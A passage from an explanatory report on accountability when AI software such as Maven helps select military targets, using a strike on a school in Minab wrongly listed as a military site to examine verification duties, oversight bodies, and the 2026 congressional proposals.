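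A machine's ranking does not verify a target either. Just Security warns that if Maven relayed the old entry unchecked, it may have given the entry "a false aura of analytical confidence", and says that a person must answer for the approval. Software could also make the duty to verify targets stricter. If a program can compare old and new images of 1,000 buildings in minutes, a commander will find it harder to argue that the comparison was not feasible. Courts have not settled that point, but it follows from a standard that depends on available means.

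Breaking the duty to verify is not automatically a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor would generally have to prove intent and knowledge, and an outdated entry does not prove either. Just Security considers a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law more realistic, because it requires only negligence. Its analysis assumed that nobody had specifically warned commanders about the building. CNN later reported that commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence, which strengthens a case for negligence. The report is weaker evidence of intent, because general warnings about old data would not have told anyone that this building was a school.

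### What each overseer can see

US doctrine separates two checks before a strike. Vetting tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, and validation tests whether the target is lawful and serves the commander's aims. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page Pentagon manual on these procedures, which warns that a lack of diligence can have "negative strategic repercussions". Yet vetting is optional, according to the reporting on Minab, so a military lawyer can validate a target whose facts nobody has rechecked. Just Security argues that a legal review of the school that started from the old DIA label would not have found the mistake.

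The published doctrine may also be out of date. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) refers to updates in the joint targeting manual. According to *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a blog post by the technology company SoftwareSeni, officials approved the new edition in April without releasing it. The post says the new edition moves people from starting strikes to supervising those that AI proposes. But this account is second-hand, relying on a June Bloomberg story, and in March Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command had said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

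| Who checks | What they can see | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Target vetters | The reports and images behind one target | Anything in databases they cannot search |
| Military lawyers | The target file and the rules of engagement | A factual error in the file |
| Test offices | How software performs on cases with known answers | Entries that go out of date after the test |
| Auditors of system logs | What the software displayed and what users opened | Whether the displayed claim was true |
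| Inspectors general | Internal records and witnesses, including secret ones | Problems that nobody has reported or chosen to audit |
| Government Accountability Office | Programmes, budgets and long-running weaknesses | Individual targets before a strike |
| Congress | Whatever agencies report, plus closed briefings | Details that the Pentagon delays or withholds |

Testers could find some of these problems in advance by planting outdated entries, copied posts and mislabelled sources in a practice database, then counting how many the software and its users detect. Bloomberg (2026) reported that the Pentagon promised in a memo of 9 March that making Maven a permanent programme would bring rigorous testing standards and clear accountability for its performance. Maven was already in wide use in the war with Iran by then, so any such testing would come after the system had been deployed.

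Funding is another constraint on oversight. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee wants the Pentagon's operational test office to check that AI systems work under realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

Directive 505 requires intelligence agencies to make their AI auditable and to audit it periodically, but their own staff carry out the audits and review the results. Although logs are most useful after something goes wrong, checking a sample every month might reveal that users approve targets without opening the source records, long before an accident forces an inquiry.

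Analysts can also take complaints about bias and poor analysis to the Analytic Ombuds, an independent official who hears them in confidence under Directive 203. Analysts at other agencies must usually go through their own agency's procedures first. This process is better suited to complaints that superiors are distorting an estimate than to urgent corrections, such as when an analyst notices a fence around a school and needs a database entry changed by the next day.

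The Pentagon's inspector general has wide powers to obtain records, but the defense secretary can block an investigation on national security grounds and must then explain the decision to Congress. President Trump dismissed the inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, is independent of the Pentagon. In 2020 it pointed out weaknesses in the target database but had no power to make anyone fix them. The school was still listed as a military site in 2026.

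### What Congress asked for in 2026

Lawmakers used letters and the annual defense bill to seek more information. In a July letter, Senator Tim Kaine asked how analysts report concerns about a target, and about two dozen senators demanded an unclassified account of the Minab strike. Letters have no legal force, so the Pentagon can answer late or in general terms.

The Senate committee's bill would go further by requiring systems to keep records of "target selection data and logic" and creating a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the repository covered reporting tools as well as targeting software, the Chinese ship case would clearly belong in it. The same bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the committee was not trying to slow the military down.

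The House committee's version would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, because members worry about how AI generates target lists. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, who calls this a "big change". The extension would bring software like Maven under a policy that now concerns weapons. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) explains that even the existing policy is hard to apply, because people disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include strong safeguards in the final bill, which Congress had not enacted by early December.

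No reported provision of either bill would require a display to show a source's reliability. A record of the data behind a target would let an investigator trace the source later, but the officer approving the strike might still not see it.

### Does more checking cost lives?

Military leaders object that time spent on review also leads to casualties. A missile launcher that escapes during a check can fire on a city or a ship an hour later. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Cooper as saying that AI can cut work from hours or days to seconds. Joseph Votel, a retired general who once led Central Command, told Task & Purpose that the command used to leave much of its information unused because it had too few analysts, and he therefore favours AI in target selection. A rule that made analysts spend their time filling in forms could leave useful warnings unread again,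 including warnings about civilians.

The critics' best reply is that this argument applies to only some targets. Suppose 2 per cent of entries are wrong and a one-hour check finds nine out of ten of them. Checking a fixed building would then prevent a mistaken strike about once in 55 cases, and the building would still be there afterwards. The same delay could make it impossible to strike a mobile launcher that a drone is watching live, but the evidence for that target is already fresh. The time limit may also be the planners' own choice. A force that decides to hit 1,000 targets on the first day of a war creates much of the time shortage it then cites as a reason for checking less.

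Delay can still be harmful when the target is a fixed site, for instance if a command post is about to order an attack. So commanders need some way to skip a check, and the rules must specify who may do so and who is told. Directive 206 lets agencies postpone sourcing for urgent operations but makes them supply it later. A comparable rule for targets could let a commander skip vetting for a stated reason, but require that the decision be recorded under the commander's name and sent to a reviewer outside the command within days. The reviewer could then see which commanders claimed urgency even for buildings that had been in place for ten years.
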